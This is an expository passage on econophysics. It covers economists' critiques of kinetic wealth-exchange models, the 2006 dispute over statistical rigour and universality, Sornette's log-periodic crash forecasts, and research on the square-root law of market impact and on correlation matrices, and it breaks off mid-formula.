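Lux mainly objected that nobody would choose to take part in such an economy. An agent who dislikes risk would refuse to bet money on a coin toss, so Lux called the models a "burglar economy". Drăgulescu and Yakovenko had partly conceded the point in 2000, writing that their results would apply best to "a closed community of gamblers". They defended the models by arguing that when many different people spend very different amounts for their own reasons, the overall flow of money is effectively random.

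A model that Lux preferred gives this defence some support. Silver, Slud and Takamoto (2002) let people trade two goods voluntarily at a market price, and changed their tastes at random each period. Changes in demand move the price, which makes some people's possessions more valuable and others' less. Wealth again settles to a Gamma distribution, so the result does not depend on burglary. But this also means that a good fit to a Gamma curve is weak evidence for any particular mechanism. Lux then gave monopoly power to as many as 40% of the agents, which raised inequality but still produced no Pareto tail. He suggested that the largest fortunes come from risky investments in new businesses.

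Lux and three other economists made a more basic objection in *Worrying trends in econophysics* (2006), a wider critique of the field. They argued that industrial economies produce income, so a model in which people only exchange a fixed total cannot realistically describe where income comes from. They also accused the modellers of confusing transactions with income.

Suppose a miller with no costs sells flour to a baker for 60, and the baker sells the bread for 100. Payments total 160, but total income is only 100, of which the miller earns 60 and the baker 40. The customers have 100 less in cash, but they have bread that they wanted more. A kinetic exchange model tracks only the cash, so the gains and losses add up to zero. If cash is treated as wealth, the customers' purchase counts only as a loss.

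### How far the reply succeeds

The modellers reply that their models describe money, not wealth. People can produce goods but not money, so every payment leaves the total amount of money unchanged, even if production has made everyone better off. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko drew this distinction in their original paper and said that they did not generally expect wealth to follow an exponential distribution. In *Colloquium*, a 2009 review, the physicist Yakovenko and the economist Rosser add that central banks do create money, but that this has little effect on the model if they create it slowly compared with the time the distribution takes to settle.

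This is a reasonable answer, but hardly anyone has been able to test it. Bank lending creates money as economists usually measure it, so Drăgulescu and Yakovenko had to count debts as negative money to keep the total fixed. Official statistics do not use that definition. The best available test would be to examine the distribution of bank balances, but Yakovenko and Rosser had been unable to obtain the data.

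The modellers have impressive evidence, but it is mostly about income. In American tax data for 1997, an exponential fits the lower 97% of incomes and a power law fits the top 3%, with the boundary at about $120,000. Average income roughly doubled between 1983 and 2001, but when Silva and Yakovenko rescaled each year's data, the lower part always fell on the same exponential curve. An exponential distribution also implies a Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1) of 0.5 for individuals and 0.375 for couples whose incomes are independent. Both are close to the American figures.

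People in these models exchange money, not income. Yakovenko and Rosser compare money to energy and income to power, a flow per unit of time, and note that people do not normally trade portions of their income. They therefore use a separate model for income, in which each person's income changes at random. Changes by fixed amounts, as with many wages, produce an exponential distribution, while percentage changes, as with returns on investments, produce a Pareto tail. This model does not require people to interact or any total to stay fixed. The income data may support it, but they do not show that kinetic exchange is the cause. Researchers have also fitted the lower part of the income distribution with Gamma and log-normal curves, so the exponential is not the only candidate.

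The reply therefore works for money, for which there are almost no data, but fails for income, for which the data are good. Wealth falls between the two. In Britain in 1996, an exponential distribution fits the wealth of about the poorest 90% of people, and Yakovenko and Rosser speculate that this group owns little besides money. That may be true, but the figures include houses and mortgages.

The models also explain little about why inequality changes or differs between countries. The top group's share of American income rose from 4% in 1983 to 20% in 2000, while the tail exponent fell from 1.8 to 1.4. The Gini coefficient for families is around 0.25 in the Nordic countries and over 0.5 in much of Latin America, compared with a Western average near 0.375. Economists need to explain these differences to predict what a tax would do.

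In *Modelling Inequality*, a philosophical study of the dispute, Thébault, Bradley and Reutlinger (2018) argue that whether a model can leave out production depends on its purpose. Leaving it out is clearly wrong for designing policy in one country, but may be reasonable for asking why the same general shape of distribution recurs in many. They leave the final verdict open. They also note that economists had made a similar criticism of a fellow economist. In 1958 Jacob Mincer complained that random models such as Champernowne's shed no light on the economics of distribution because they ignored individual choice.

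### Work in 2025 and 2026

Physicists are still producing new versions of these models. *Kinetic modelling of economic markets with individual and collective transactions* (2025) extends them beyond trades between two people, and *Exploring the impact of multi-agent wealth exchange model on inequality reduction* (2025) examines whether exchanges among several agents reduce inequality. Both papers build largely on earlier work in physics journals.

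*A New Model for the Income Distribution* (2026) proposes an exchange rule that gives an exponential distribution for small amounts and a Pareto tail for large ones, an improvement on the basic model, which has no Pareto tail. But the paper does not keep money, wealth and income separate, as Drăgulescu and Yakovenko's defence requires. It describes the classic models as transferring money while total wealth stays constant, and it uses its own model of wealth to explain income.

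Other recent work uses the models for purposes that have little to do with explaining an economy. *Relations Among Different Inequality Measures in Complex Systems* (2025) uses them alongside earthquake models to compare measures of inequality. In one of its exchange models, agents trade only with others of similar wealth rank, which concentrates wealth heavily when the permitted range is narrow. *Fluctuations and multifractality in stochastic models of interface growth and population dynamics* (2026) studies Bouchaud and Mézard's model as part of the mathematics of growing surfaces and populations. The objection about production does not apply to that use, since the equations interest physicists whether or not they describe an economy.

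## The 2006 dispute between economists and econophysicists

In *Worrying trends in econophysics*, the economists Mauro Gallegati, Steve Keen, Thomas Lux and Paul Ormerod made four complaints about econophysicists: that they did not know earlier work in economics, resisted rigorous statistics, expected to find universal regularities in many areas of economic activity, and used exchange models that leave out production.

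The paper is hard to dismiss as economists defending their territory. Ormerod had written *The Death of Economics*, Keen had written *Debunking Economics*, and all four economists had contributed to econophysics. They conceived the paper at an econophysics conference in Canberra in November 2005, and it opened the conference proceedings in *Physica A*. The conference's organisers, Di Matteo and Aste, welcomed the criticism in *No Worries* (2007) because it came from economists who had always supported the field. The four also credited physicists with real findings. They considered it beyond doubt that fat tails occur in all financial markets, and praised the discovery that measured correlations between assets are very unreliable.

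### Firm sizes and the earlier economics

Most firms are small and a few are enormous. Physicists studied this pattern in the 1990s, but economists had known about it for decades. In 1955 Herbert Simon showed how such a distribution can arise. If a constant share a of all growth goes to newcomers and the rest goes to existing units in proportion to their size, sizes settle into a power law with a tail exponent of 1/(1 − a). If new firms account for 6% of growth, the exponent is 1.06, which is the figure for American firms.

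Stanley's group reported in 1996 that growth rates vary less among large firms than among small ones. Economists had noticed this in the early 1960s, but here the physicists added a measurement of how fast the variation shrinks. They found that it falls roughly in inverse proportion to the sixth root of a firm's size, so the growth rates of firms with 100 times the sales are a little under half as variable. If a large firm were a bundle of independent small ones, its growth would be a tenth as variable, so the parts of a firm must rise and fall together to some extent.

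The four economists were also less sure than many physicists that firm sizes follow a power law. Data sets tend to miss small firms, other distributions were plausible, and the power law might be a by-product of aggregating the data.

McCauley replied that Simon had anticipated no quantitative result in econophysics and had produced no mathematical model of a market. That is fair for financial returns, but Simon's growth model is mathematical and anticipates the work on firms. McCauley also argued more broadly that econophysicists are safer ignoring standard economics texts and should study earlier economists mainly to avoid repeating their mistakes. Those mistakes are a poor reason to overlook economists' measurements, even if they may justify rejecting a theory. Simon's model assumes neither rational agents nor equilibrium, so physicists could have used it without accepting anything they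 objected to.

### Why a straight line is weak evidence for a power law

For a power law, the logarithm of the probability of exceeding x is a constant minus ζ · log x. This is a straight line with slope −ζ on logarithmic axes, and physicists often treated a roughly straight line as proof of a power law. The four economists objected that lognormal data can look much the same.

A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm has a normal distribution. This happens when the quantity is the product of many independent random factors, as with a firm that grows by a random percentage each year. Gabaix's growth mechanism gives a power law instead because it adds a minimum size. On logarithmic axes the lognormal curve bends downward, but it bends slowly if the distribution is wide. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, drew 100 values above 15 from a lognormal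 distribution whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 2. The slope of the theoretical curve steepens from about −0.8 at 15 to −1.3 at 150. But only about eight of 100 such values exceed 150, too few to reveal the bend, so the plot looks roughly straight.

Fitting a line through a histogram by least squares makes things worse. Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 values from a true power law with a tail exponent of 1.5. Fits to the histogram gave 0.39 or 0.19, depending on bin width, with error margins of 0.05 or less. A user would have confidently concluded that the distribution has no finite average, although it has one. Fits to the cumulative curve came much closer, at 1.48 and 1.49.

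They proposed a procedure with three steps:

1. **Fit the tail.** Choose a minimum value x_min and estimate the tail exponent from the n values at or above it, using ζ = n / Σ ln(xᵢ/x_min). Repeat this for every possible minimum. Keep the one for which the largest gap between the cumulative curves of the data and the fitted power law is smallest.
2. **Test the fit.** Generate about 2,500 artificial data sets that follow the fitted power law above the minimum and resemble the real data below it. Fit each of them from scratch and measure its gap. If no more than 10% of them have a larger gap than the real data, reject the power law.
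3. **Compare alternatives.** Calculate how likely the data are under the power law and under a rival such as the lognormal. Prefer the better one only if the difference is larger than chance would produce.

In the second step, the researcher has to fit a separate curve to each artificial data set because the original curve was adjusted to suit the real data. Comparing the artificial data with that original curve would make the real fit look too good. The third step is needed because a power law can pass the test even when another distribution would fit equally well.

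Clauset and colleagues applied this to 24 data sets that researchers had thought might follow power laws. They ruled out a power law for seven, including the fortunes of the 400 richest Americans. They found the power law truly convincing only for the frequencies of words in *Moby-Dick*. City populations passed the second step easily, but a lognormal fits them about as well. The tail exponent for cities was 1.37, while researchers usually quote a value of about 1.

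The result of the second step depends partly on the amount of data. The data on religious denominations passed with only 39 observations in the tail, while the data on links to web sites failed with about 29,000. A small sample rarely fails, and a very large one can fail because of a trivial departure. As with bank losses, the distinction may not matter to an engineer who only needs to prepare for rare overloads, as Clauset and colleagues noted.

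McCauley called the confusion with the lognormal an old wives' tale that careful work on returns avoids. He had a point about stock returns, since the samples are huge and economists had confirmed the fat tails with their own methods. He also defended the neglect of econometrics, arguing that econometricians choose a model in advance and force the data to fit it, while his group deduces its model from histograms. But he added that many models can fit any finite set of histograms, which is a good argument for testing rival models against each other, as the four economists wanted.

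### Universal regularities

McCauley, who saw no reason to expect universality in economics, largely conceded this charge.

Bouchaud (2009), in *The (Unfortunate) Complexity of the Economy*, defended the expectation, writing that price changes, company sizes and personal wealth all have power-law tails that are "to a large extent universal". Markets alternate between quiet periods and bursts of activity, as do turbulent fluids, magnets and spreading cracks. In those physical systems, the bursts come from interactions between many different parts, and he thought markets probably work the same way. He also argued that few details of individual behaviour affect how a large system behaves, just as the equations of fluid flow do not depend on the shape of the molecules.

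However, Bouchaud's three examples have different exponents: about 3 for stock returns, about 1 for firms, and mostly between 1 and 2 for wealth. The distributions have similar shapes, but physicists expect systems in the same universality class to share an exponent as well. In *Why Oh Why Can't We Have Better Econophysics?* (2007), Cosma Shalizi, a statistician with a doctorate in statistical physics, explained what else is missing. He pointed out that a crude model of traders would be good enough if someone had proved that all plausible models of human choice belong to the same universality class, and if researchers cared only about behaviour near the critical point. Nobody has proved this, and economists care about much more than behaviour near the critical point.

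The four economists sometimes fell into the same habit. They listed as a discovery that extinctions of firms follow nearly the same statistical pattern as those of species, a claim Shalizi doubted. Ormerod had also argued that the lengths of recessions follow a power law.

### Predicting crashes from accelerating oscillations

The work of Didier Sornette, Anders Johansen and colleagues on predicting financial crashes had problems with both statistics and universality. The four economists complained that this "log-periodic" work had led to doomsday speculations in serious journals, although nobody had rigorously checked its stock market forecasts.

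In the model, traders imitate their neighbours, and do so more strongly as a bubble grows. Near a critical strength of imitation, a small disturbance can make most of them sell at once. Investors know a crash is possible, so they hold the asset only if its price rises fast enough to compensate them. The expected rise per day is κ · h, where κ is the fraction they would lose in a crash and h is the chance of a crash that day. If they would lose 20% in a crash, the price must rise 0.2% a day when h is 1%, and 1% a day when h is 5%. The price therefore rises faster and faster as the crash approaches.

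If the traders also form groups within groups, the rise oscillates:

log p(t) = A + B · (tc − t)^β · [1 + C · cos(ω · log(tc − t) + φ)]

Here p(t) is the price at time t, tc is the critical time at which a crash is most likely, β determines how sharply the price accelerates, and ω determines how quickly the oscillations shorten. Past crashes typically have ω = 6.36, which makes each cycle about 2.7 times shorter than the one before. The forecaster estimates tc by fitting all seven parameters to the price so far.

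*Predicting Financial Crashes Using Discrete Scale Invariance* reported "remarkable universality", meaning that the cycles shortened by approximately the same ratio before every crash in its sample, including those of 1929 and 1987. The pattern essentially never appeared in about 100,000 years of simulated trading, but the simulation used a single model of random prices, so other random models might still produce the pattern. In *A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*, James Feigenbaum looked for the cycles in daily price changes instead of prices. This is a stricter test, because a price is the sum of all past changes, and sums of random numbers often produce smooth swings that look like cycles. He could not reject the hypothesis that the cycles were random.

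Feigenbaum also found that the oscillations before a crash were no longer statistically significant if he left out the final year of data, which is a problem for a method meant to give advance warning. Sornette and Johansen replied in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes* that they would not have made a forecast so early. They admitted that they had never stated a precise method of prediction, but said that a single failure did not justify rejecting the model.

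Some of the sharpest criticism came from other physicists. Bouchaud had co-written one of the first papers on the idea in 1996, but soon joined colleagues at his investment firm in arguing against it. In *Are Financial Crashes Predictable?*, Laloux, Potters and colleagues disclosed that the firm had bought $1 million of options in May 1995 because Sornette predicted a crash in Japanese government bonds. The crash did not come, and the firm avoided a loss only by trading carefully. Supporters of the method had publicised a successful forecast of October 1997 without mentioning this failure.

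Even the successful prediction was only partly correct. Major lows in the S&P 500 had come at intervals of 403, 182 and 97 days, which suggested another low after about 48 days, and the market fell after 44 days. But the same sequence implied a further fall about 20 days later, which did not occur.

*Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* (2010) examined 11 crashes in Hong Kong between 1970 and 2008. Only seven had fitted parameters within the ranges that Johansen and Sornette had specified after studying earlier crashes. The model could have predicted the market's fall in 2008. However, its mechanism requires investors to expect a rising price throughout the bubble, and early fits of the model included periods of decline.

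The table lists some of the forecasts that Sornette or his group made in advance.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Japanese government bonds: crash around the end of May 1995 | No crash |
| US stocks: fall in autumn 1997 | Fell in October, record high about a month later |
| US stocks: severe decline from early 2003 into 2004 | Rose |
| Brazilian stocks: turning point in late 2009 | Growth slowed, but the 11% fall came about two weeks after the window |
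| US corporate bonds: turning point between October 2009 and February 2010 | Turned one to two months before the window |
| Gold: turning point between October 2009 and September 2010 | Fell 11% in 20 days, within the window |
| Cotton: turning point between December 2009 and April 2010 | Fell 12% within the window, but the group's own index showed the bubble still growing |

Sornette accepted that the forecast for 2003 and 2004 had "clearly demonstrated the limits" of the approach, in a statement quoted by the investment research site CXO Advisory. He planned to extend the theory to include the Federal Reserve's actions and the effect of the dollar.

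The last four forecasts were a more serious test. The group published them in encoded form and revealed them in May 2010, so it could not quietly drop the failures. ETH Zurich, Sornette's university, reported turning points within the window for three of the four assets in *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2010). But every window had opened before the group sealed the forecast, and the window for gold was almost 11 months long. Judging whether the method beat chance is hard without knowing how often such assets fall by 11% in that time. Gold rose to a record high in 2011.

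Sornette's group later adapted the model to predict rebounds after long declines. *Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets* (2010) reported highly significant results on data not used to fit the model. The study used error diagrams, which compare the share of events that a method misses with the share of time its alarms are active. Error diagrams are a better way to evaluate forecasts than a list of successes because they penalise false alarms.

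McCauley thought the model had too many free parameters to be falsifiable. His claim is too strong, since forecasts with dates can fail, and some of these forecasts failed. But the failures had little effect on the theory, because its supporters could always add a factor or refine an indicator.

### The case against economics

McCauley agreed with the four economists that it is silly to assume that money is conserved, but disagreed that econophysicists should learn from economics. In his view, the physicist M. F. M. Osborne had falsified the standard theory of supply and demand by 1977. McCauley proposed that economics students drop some of their microeconomics and macroeconomics to make room for statistical physics, nonlinear dynamics and cell biology.

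The financial crisis gave this kind of criticism a much larger audience. Bouchaud (2008), in *Economics needs a scientific revolution*, argued that economists had turned assumptions such as rational behaviour and efficient markets into axioms. An edited version appeared in *Nature* in October 2008. Bouchaud recalled an economist telling him that these concepts were so strong that they "supersede any empirical observation".

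Bouchaud's best examples concern the damage a wrong model can do. The Black–Scholes formula treats crashes as practically impossible. Investors relied on it to protect themselves against falling prices, and he blames their hedging for destabilising the market in October 1987, when it fell 23% in a day. Before 2008, banks valued packages of risky mortgages with models that underestimated the chance of many borrowers defaulting together.

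*Does economics need a scientific revolution?* (2009) replied that economics needs accurate measurement rather than a revolution, and that Bouchaud had no theory to replace the old one. Bouchaud himself had described the alternatives as "patchy and disorganized". But banks could have stopped relying on a bad model of defaults without waiting for a new theory of the economy.

The claim that economists never test their axioms is weaker. Shalizi had pointed out a year earlier that experimental economists had tested the standard account of rational choice and found it false. A fairer complaint is that most economists kept using it anyway. Shalizi thought this was defensible up to a point. Classical physics is also false, since it predicts that ordinary matter should collapse in a flash of ultraviolet light, but it works very well for many purposes. Similarly, the rational model may be a tolerable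 approximation when decisions are simple enough for people to get right and motives such as fairness matter little.

Shalizi was harder on the physicists. Statistical physicists, despite the name, learn no statistics. Theorists usually leave data analysis to experimenters, and when their simulations give unclear results, they can run them for longer, which an economist with 50 years of data on recessions cannot do. The successes of econophysics came mostly from very large data sets, which can make up for crude methods, and relied on little that was distinctive to physics. Shalizi thought economists could have got the same results if they had learned more about random processes.

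Shalizi also complained that econophysicists used too little physics, repeatedly returning to random walks, power laws and models of magnets. The example he most admired came from the economist John Sutton, who looked for inequalities that should hold across a wide class of models of an industry and then checked them against data. Thermodynamics similarly sets an upper limit on the efficiency of any heat engine without describing its parts. Sutton even published in the physics journal *Physica A*, but the econophysicists who cited him mainly used him as a reference for an old law of firm growth.

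Shalizi mentioned the shortage of academic jobs as a reason physicists had moved into finance, but he put more weight on the stock market boom. The number of abstracts in the physics preprint archive that contained the word "market" rose from 25 in 1998 to 108 in 2001, then fell to 79 in 2004, which fits that explanation. But the number rose again to 124 in 2006, well after the technology bubble had burst.

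Di Matteo and Aste were more optimistic. They expected a healthy research community to discard bad models over time, and warned that strict screening could suppress dissent from mainstream economics. But they also gave some reason to doubt this optimism, admitting that physicists had to do econophysics on the side because no university had a chair in it, and that this could lead to "dilettantism". Roehner (2010), in *Fifteen years of econophysics*, noted that publishing in physics journals also freed econophysicists from the control of economists' referees, which Roehner considered rigid and fairly arbitrary. But referees who had read Simon would have been more likely to notice when a physicist rediscovered his results.

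The dispute did not bring the two fields closer. Roehner judged that the gulf between them had widened over 15 years. He found that only three articles in *Nature* had mentioned Bouchaud's essay by March 2010, and he thought the crisis had led hardly anyone to question the axioms.

### Later assessments

Ormerod (2016), in *Ten years after "Worrying trends in econophysics"*, reported that econophysics still had little influence on economists or policy makers. Physicists' ignorance of the economics literature and their weak statistics remained obstacles. His new criticism was that econophysicists seemed to think good science was enough to win recognition and paid too little attention to what policy makers want. He suggested three problems where economists' answers had not satisfied officials: how people behave in an online society, how networks affect the business cycle, and how to measure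 output when much of it is digital.

Ormerod's paper appeared in a special issue on whether economics can be a physical science. *Economics made simple with physics models*, a Europhysics News summary of that issue, concedes much of what the critics had said. It accepts that universality may be the exception in economics, that many early models were "simplistic rather than simple", and that nobody had clearly shown that econophysics models were better than standard ones.

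By 2026 Bouchaud was describing the use of borrowed ideas such as criticality as a search for general mechanisms compatible with the data, which is easier to defend than a claim to have found universal laws.

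## Price impact and correlation matrices, work that finance took up

Even the economists who criticised econophysics in 2006 praised its work on correlations between assets. Physicists also did well with price impact, the average price change associated with a buy or sell order of a given size. Both matter to anyone who manages a large portfolio, because a wrong estimate of either costs money.

### Order books and Kyle's model

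Most stock exchanges keep an order book, a list of offers to trade. A limit order is an offer to buy or sell at a stated price or better, and it waits in the book until someone accepts it or its owner cancels it. A market order trades immediately with the best offers available. Suppose sellers offer 300 shares at $10.01 and 500 at $10.02. A market order to buy 400 shares takes all 300 at $10.01 and 100 at $10.02, which raises the lowest price on offer from $10.01 to $10.02.

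Buying can also raise the price because of what it suggests about the asset. The economist Albert Kyle published the standard model of this in 1985. One trader knows what an asset is worth, and others trade for unrelated reasons. A dealer sees only the total of their orders. Heavy buying might come from the informed trader, so the dealer raises the price:

price change = λ · Q, with λ = σ_v / (2σ_u)

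Here Q is the net amount bought, σ_v is the standard deviation of the asset's value as the dealer sees it, and σ_u is the standard deviation of the uninformed orders. If σ_v is $1 and σ_u is 10,000 shares, net buying of 1,000 shares raises the price by 5 cents, and 4,000 shares by 20 cents. Economists call the coefficient Kyle's lambda and use it to measure how hard an asset is to trade.

### The square-root law

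Large investors usually split an order into many small ones, called child orders, and trade them over hours or days. The whole sequence is a metaorder. Linear impact implies that a metaorder four times as large moves the price four times as far, but researchers who measured metaorders found something close to

price change = K · σ · √(Q/V)

where Q is the size of the metaorder, V the market's daily trading volume, σ the daily volatility, and K a constant of about one. If volatility is 2% and K is 1, an order for 1% of the daily volume moves the price 0.2%. An order for 4% moves it 0.4%, not 0.8%. The trader pays the rising price along the way, so the larger order costs eight times as much in total. With linear impact it would cost 16 times as much.

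Axtell and Farmer (2025) point out in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance* that this formula is odd. One would expect a smooth response to demand to be roughly linear for small orders, but a square root is infinitely steep at zero, so tiny orders have outsized effects. In the example, an order for 0.01% of the daily volume moves the price 0.02%, a tenth as much as an order 100 times its size. The speed of execution also hardly matters. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026) compare two equal metaorders in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, one executed at 0.1% of the market's volume and the other at 1%. The second finishes ten times sooner, but both move the price by essentially the same amount.

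The formula came partly from outside physics. *Market Impact in a Latent Order Book* (2018) cites early evidence from Barra, a company that sold risk models to investors, and from Robert Almgren and colleagues, who used Citigroup's records. The table shows some of the estimates that Sato and Kanazawa collected in *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024). An exponent of 0.5 means square-root impact, and an exponent of 1 means linear impact.

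| Source of the orders | Market | Years | Metaorders | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | US stocks | 2001–2003 | 29,509 | 0.6 |
| Clients of the data firm ANcerno | US stocks | 2007–2009 | 6.9 million | 0.47 |
| AllianceBernstein | US stocks | 2009–2011 | 12,500 | 0.5 |
| Various traders | Bitcoin | 2011–2013 | 1 million | 0.5 |
| Capital Fund Management | Stocks in four regions | 2011–2013 | 1.6 million | 0.6 |
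| Capital Fund Management | Options | 2013–2016 | 450,000 | 0.4–0.43 |
| BNP Paribas | Korean options | 2016–2018 | 149,441 | 0.53–0.56 |

*Impact is not just volatility* (2019) argues that volatility alone cannot explain the square-root law. The two could be mistaken for each other because the typical size of price fluctuations grows with the square root of time. If a trader buys at a steady rate, an order four times as large takes four times as long, so the price would typically move twice as far even if the order had no effect. But these fluctuations have no preferred direction and average to zero, whereas the square-root law describes the average movement in the direction of the trade.

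That average is hard to measure precisely. If the 1% order takes a whole day, its impact of 0.2% is small compared with ordinary movements of about 2%, so it accounts for only about 1% of the variance. *Order flow and price formation* (2021) gives this as the reason statistical estimates of impact explain so little of the variation in prices. It also reports deviations from the square root, and *Market Impact* (2018) describes the claim that duration makes no difference as still controversial.

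### Predictable orders and unpredictable prices

Order splitting also affects the sequence of buy and sell orders. In *The long memory of the efficient market* (2004), Lillo and Farmer studied 20 stocks on the London Stock Exchange from 1999 to 2002. They labelled each buy order +1 and each sell order −1, and measured the correlation between the signs of orders that were τ orders apart. The correlation fell roughly as τ^(−0.6), so it shrinks only about fourfold when τ grows tenfold. It was still detectable after thousands of orders, spanning several days. Statisticians call such slow decay long memory. A group that included Bouchaud independently found the same pattern in Paris, and *How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand* (2008) reported it for every stock that researchers had examined.

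Because buying raises prices, predictable buy orders should make prices predictable too and give traders easy profits. Lillo and Farmer found at least part of the reason they don't. When buy orders are likely, each one tends to be smaller relative to the number of shares on offer at the best price, so it is less likely to use them up and push the price higher. For example, suppose the next order has a 60% chance of being a buy. The price remains unpredictable if a buy raises it by 0.8 cents on average and a sale lowers it by 1.2 cents, because 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.4 × 1.2.

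Traders might create long memory in order signs by imitating each other or by splitting their orders. In 2005 Lillo, Szabolcs Mike and Farmer calculated how splitting would affect the correlation between signs. Roughly speaking, two orders that are τ apart have related signs only if they belong to the same metaorder, which must then have more than τ child orders. If the number of child orders has a tail exponent of α, the chance that a randomly chosen order belongs to a metaorder that long falls as τ^(−(α−1)), since longer metaorders contribute more orders each. The correlation falls at the same rate. With α = 1.5, the exponent is 0.5, close to what Lillo and Farmer had measured.

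Testing this requires knowing who placed each order, which public data do not show. Kyoto University announced in a 2023 press release, *株式市場での注文流の長期記憶性の起源解明*, that Yuki Sato and Kiyoshi Kanazawa had confirmed the prediction 18 years later with data from the Tokyo Stock Exchange. In a commentary on their work, the American Physical Society described the measured value of α as remarkably close to 3/2.

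### The latent order book

Because investors hold back most of a large order, the visible order book contains only a small fraction of the shares that people want to trade. *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011) explained the square-root law by a scarcity of willing traders near the current price. Its explanation uses a latent order book, which includes both visible orders and those that people intend to place later.

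Suppose people would sell 100 shares at one cent above the current price, 200 at two cents, 300 at three cents, and so on. A buyer must take 5,500 shares to use up the first 10 cents and 21,000, nearly four times as many, to use up the first 20. In general, if the number of shares per unit of price is b · x at a distance x from the current price, buying Q shares moves the price by Δ, where

b · Δ² / 2 = Q, so Δ = √(2Q/b)

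Physicists reached this picture partly by trial and error. Axtell and Farmer recount that early simulations, in which traders placed and cancelled orders at random, did not produce a book of this shape. Prices in these simulations also tended to reverse, so a simple strategy would have made money. Jonathan Donier and colleagues showed in 2015 that in their kind of model, the price behaves like an ordinary random walk only if the latent book has the linear shape. As the price moves, it keeps using up nearby orders, so few remain there.

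### Gabaix's theory and the Tokyo data

Gabaix, Gopikrishnan, Plerou and Stanley explained the square root differently. They had traced large price movements to large investment institutions in a 2003 *Nature* paper, and they developed their theory in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2006. In the theory, fund sizes have a tail exponent of 1, and funds trade in a way that gives metaorder sizes a tail exponent β of about 1.5. Dealers charge more for large orders because holding a large position is risky. Impact then grows as Q^(β−1), which is a square root if β is 1.5.

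The theory also gives the tail exponent of 3 for stock returns. If a price movement is proportional to the square root of order size, a movement twice as large requires an order four times as large. Such orders are 4^1.5 = 8 times rarer, and a power law with exponent 3 also falls by a factor of 2^3 = 8 when the movement doubles.

Farmer, Austin Gerig, Lillo and Henri Waelbroeck later extended Kyle's model to dealers who estimate how much of a metaorder is still to come. In their theory, impact grows as Q^(α−1), where α again describes the number of child orders. Their theory and Gabaix's both allow the impact exponent to differ between stocks. In Gabaix's, a stock with β = 1.3 should have an impact exponent of 0.3. The latent order book model gives an exponent of 0.5 for every stock once orders are large enough.

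Sato and Kanazawa could compare these predictions because they had complete records of orders on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from January 2012 to November 2019. The records include the virtual server that sent each order, which let them group orders by trader. They counted consecutive market orders in the same direction by one trader on one day as a metaorder, which gave about 100 million metaorders. To measure impact, they used only those that lasted more than 60 seconds.

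Earlier researchers had mostly pooled different stocks to get enough data. Sato and Kanazawa fitted the impact exponent for each stock separately, with at least 100,000 metaorders per stock. The exchange reshuffled its server identifiers when it upgraded its system in September 2015, so they treated the periods before and after as separate data sets, with 942 and 1,357 stocks. The 2,299 exponents averaged 0.489. Sato and Kanazawa also simulated a market with an exponent of exactly one half, to see how much variation chance alone would produce, and concluded that the real exponents were consistent with one half, as were those of 1,293 individual traders. Neither α nor β predicted which stocks had higher impact exponents, so they rejected both Gabaix's theory and that of Farmer and his co-authors.

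The Tokyo results are much better evidence of universality than econophysicists had for wealth or firm sizes, where the exponents differ. Their main weakness is the definition of a trader. The trader identifiers correspond roughly to member firms of the exchange, which may trade for many clients, so some metaorders probably combine several investors' decisions. Bouchaud's column *What the Tokyo data cornucopia reveals about market impact* treats the results as direct evidence that impact is mechanical, because the law holds for informed and uninformed traders alike. That conclusion is less secure than the exponent because it depends on telling different kinds of investors apart.

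Researchers have since tested the law with less detailed data. In *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, Vasaikar (2026) reconstructed metaorders in Apple shares from 178 days of anonymous orders and found that a square root fitted better than a straight line or a logarithm. But Vasaikar fixed the exponent at one half in advance, so the study did not independently measure it.

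### Why the explanation is still open

The Tokyo data also conflicted with the latent order book theory. The theory says that impact grows linearly with order size for very small orders and with the square root of size for larger ones. In the data, the change comes at order sizes 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theory predicts. Bouchaud, who had advocated the theory for 15 years, wrote that its mathematics seemed to need "a complete overhaul" and that he and his colleagues might have been "heading in the wrong direction altogether".

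The latent order book model also predicts too strong a dependence on trading speed. When a metaorder of size Q makes up only a small share φ of trading while it is under way, the model gives an impact proportional to √(φQ) rather than √Q. Trading the same amount ten times faster should then move the price about 3.2 times as far, but no effect close to that size appears in the data.

*Diffusive in plain sight* (Bonart, 2026) instead derives the law from the unpredictability of prices. If other traders eliminate every predictable pattern, the price must be unpredictable both with and without a given investor's trades. The investor's impact is the difference between those two prices. If the trades are unrelated to other price movements, the impact must also be unpredictable, and its typical size grows with the square root of the number of trades.

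Bouchaud and colleagues object that this gives the typical size of the impact, not its average in the direction of the trade. Under the square-root law, each child order has less effect than the one before, so the market would somehow have to respond to how long a metaorder has been running. They doubt that anyone can tell that from anonymous orders. Bonart argues that nobody needs to identify investors, because competition removes any predictable pattern their trades create. But his argument applies to investors who trade in a steady pattern over time. On one reading, it implies that a metaorder placed long after the investor's previous one should not follow the law. Data from Capital Fund Management do not seem to fit this, although Bouchaud and colleagues want to check more carefully.

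Simulations may help separate the explanations. In *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) built an agent-based model of an order book and calibrated it to the Tokyo exchange. They concluded that the law requires both that traders split their orders and that new offers replace those already taken.

### Separating signal from noise in correlations

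Markowitz's portfolio theory requires the correlation between every pair of assets. A portfolio of 400 stocks has 79,800 such correlations. An investor with 1,600 days of data, more than six years, has 640,000 returns to estimate them from, or only about eight per correlation. Many of the estimates will therefore be partly noise.

Physicists had studied matrices of random numbers since the 1950s, originally to understand the energy levels of heavy atomic nuclei. To apply the theory to stocks, one first rescales each stock's returns to have a variance of 1 and breaks the correlation matrix down into portfolios whose returns are uncorrelated with one another. Each portfolio has an eigenvalue, which is the variance of its return. If the stocks are really uncorrelated, every true eigenvalue is 1. But the measured eigenvalues vary by chance, and for large samples they lie between

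(1 − √(N/T))² and (1 + √(N/T))²

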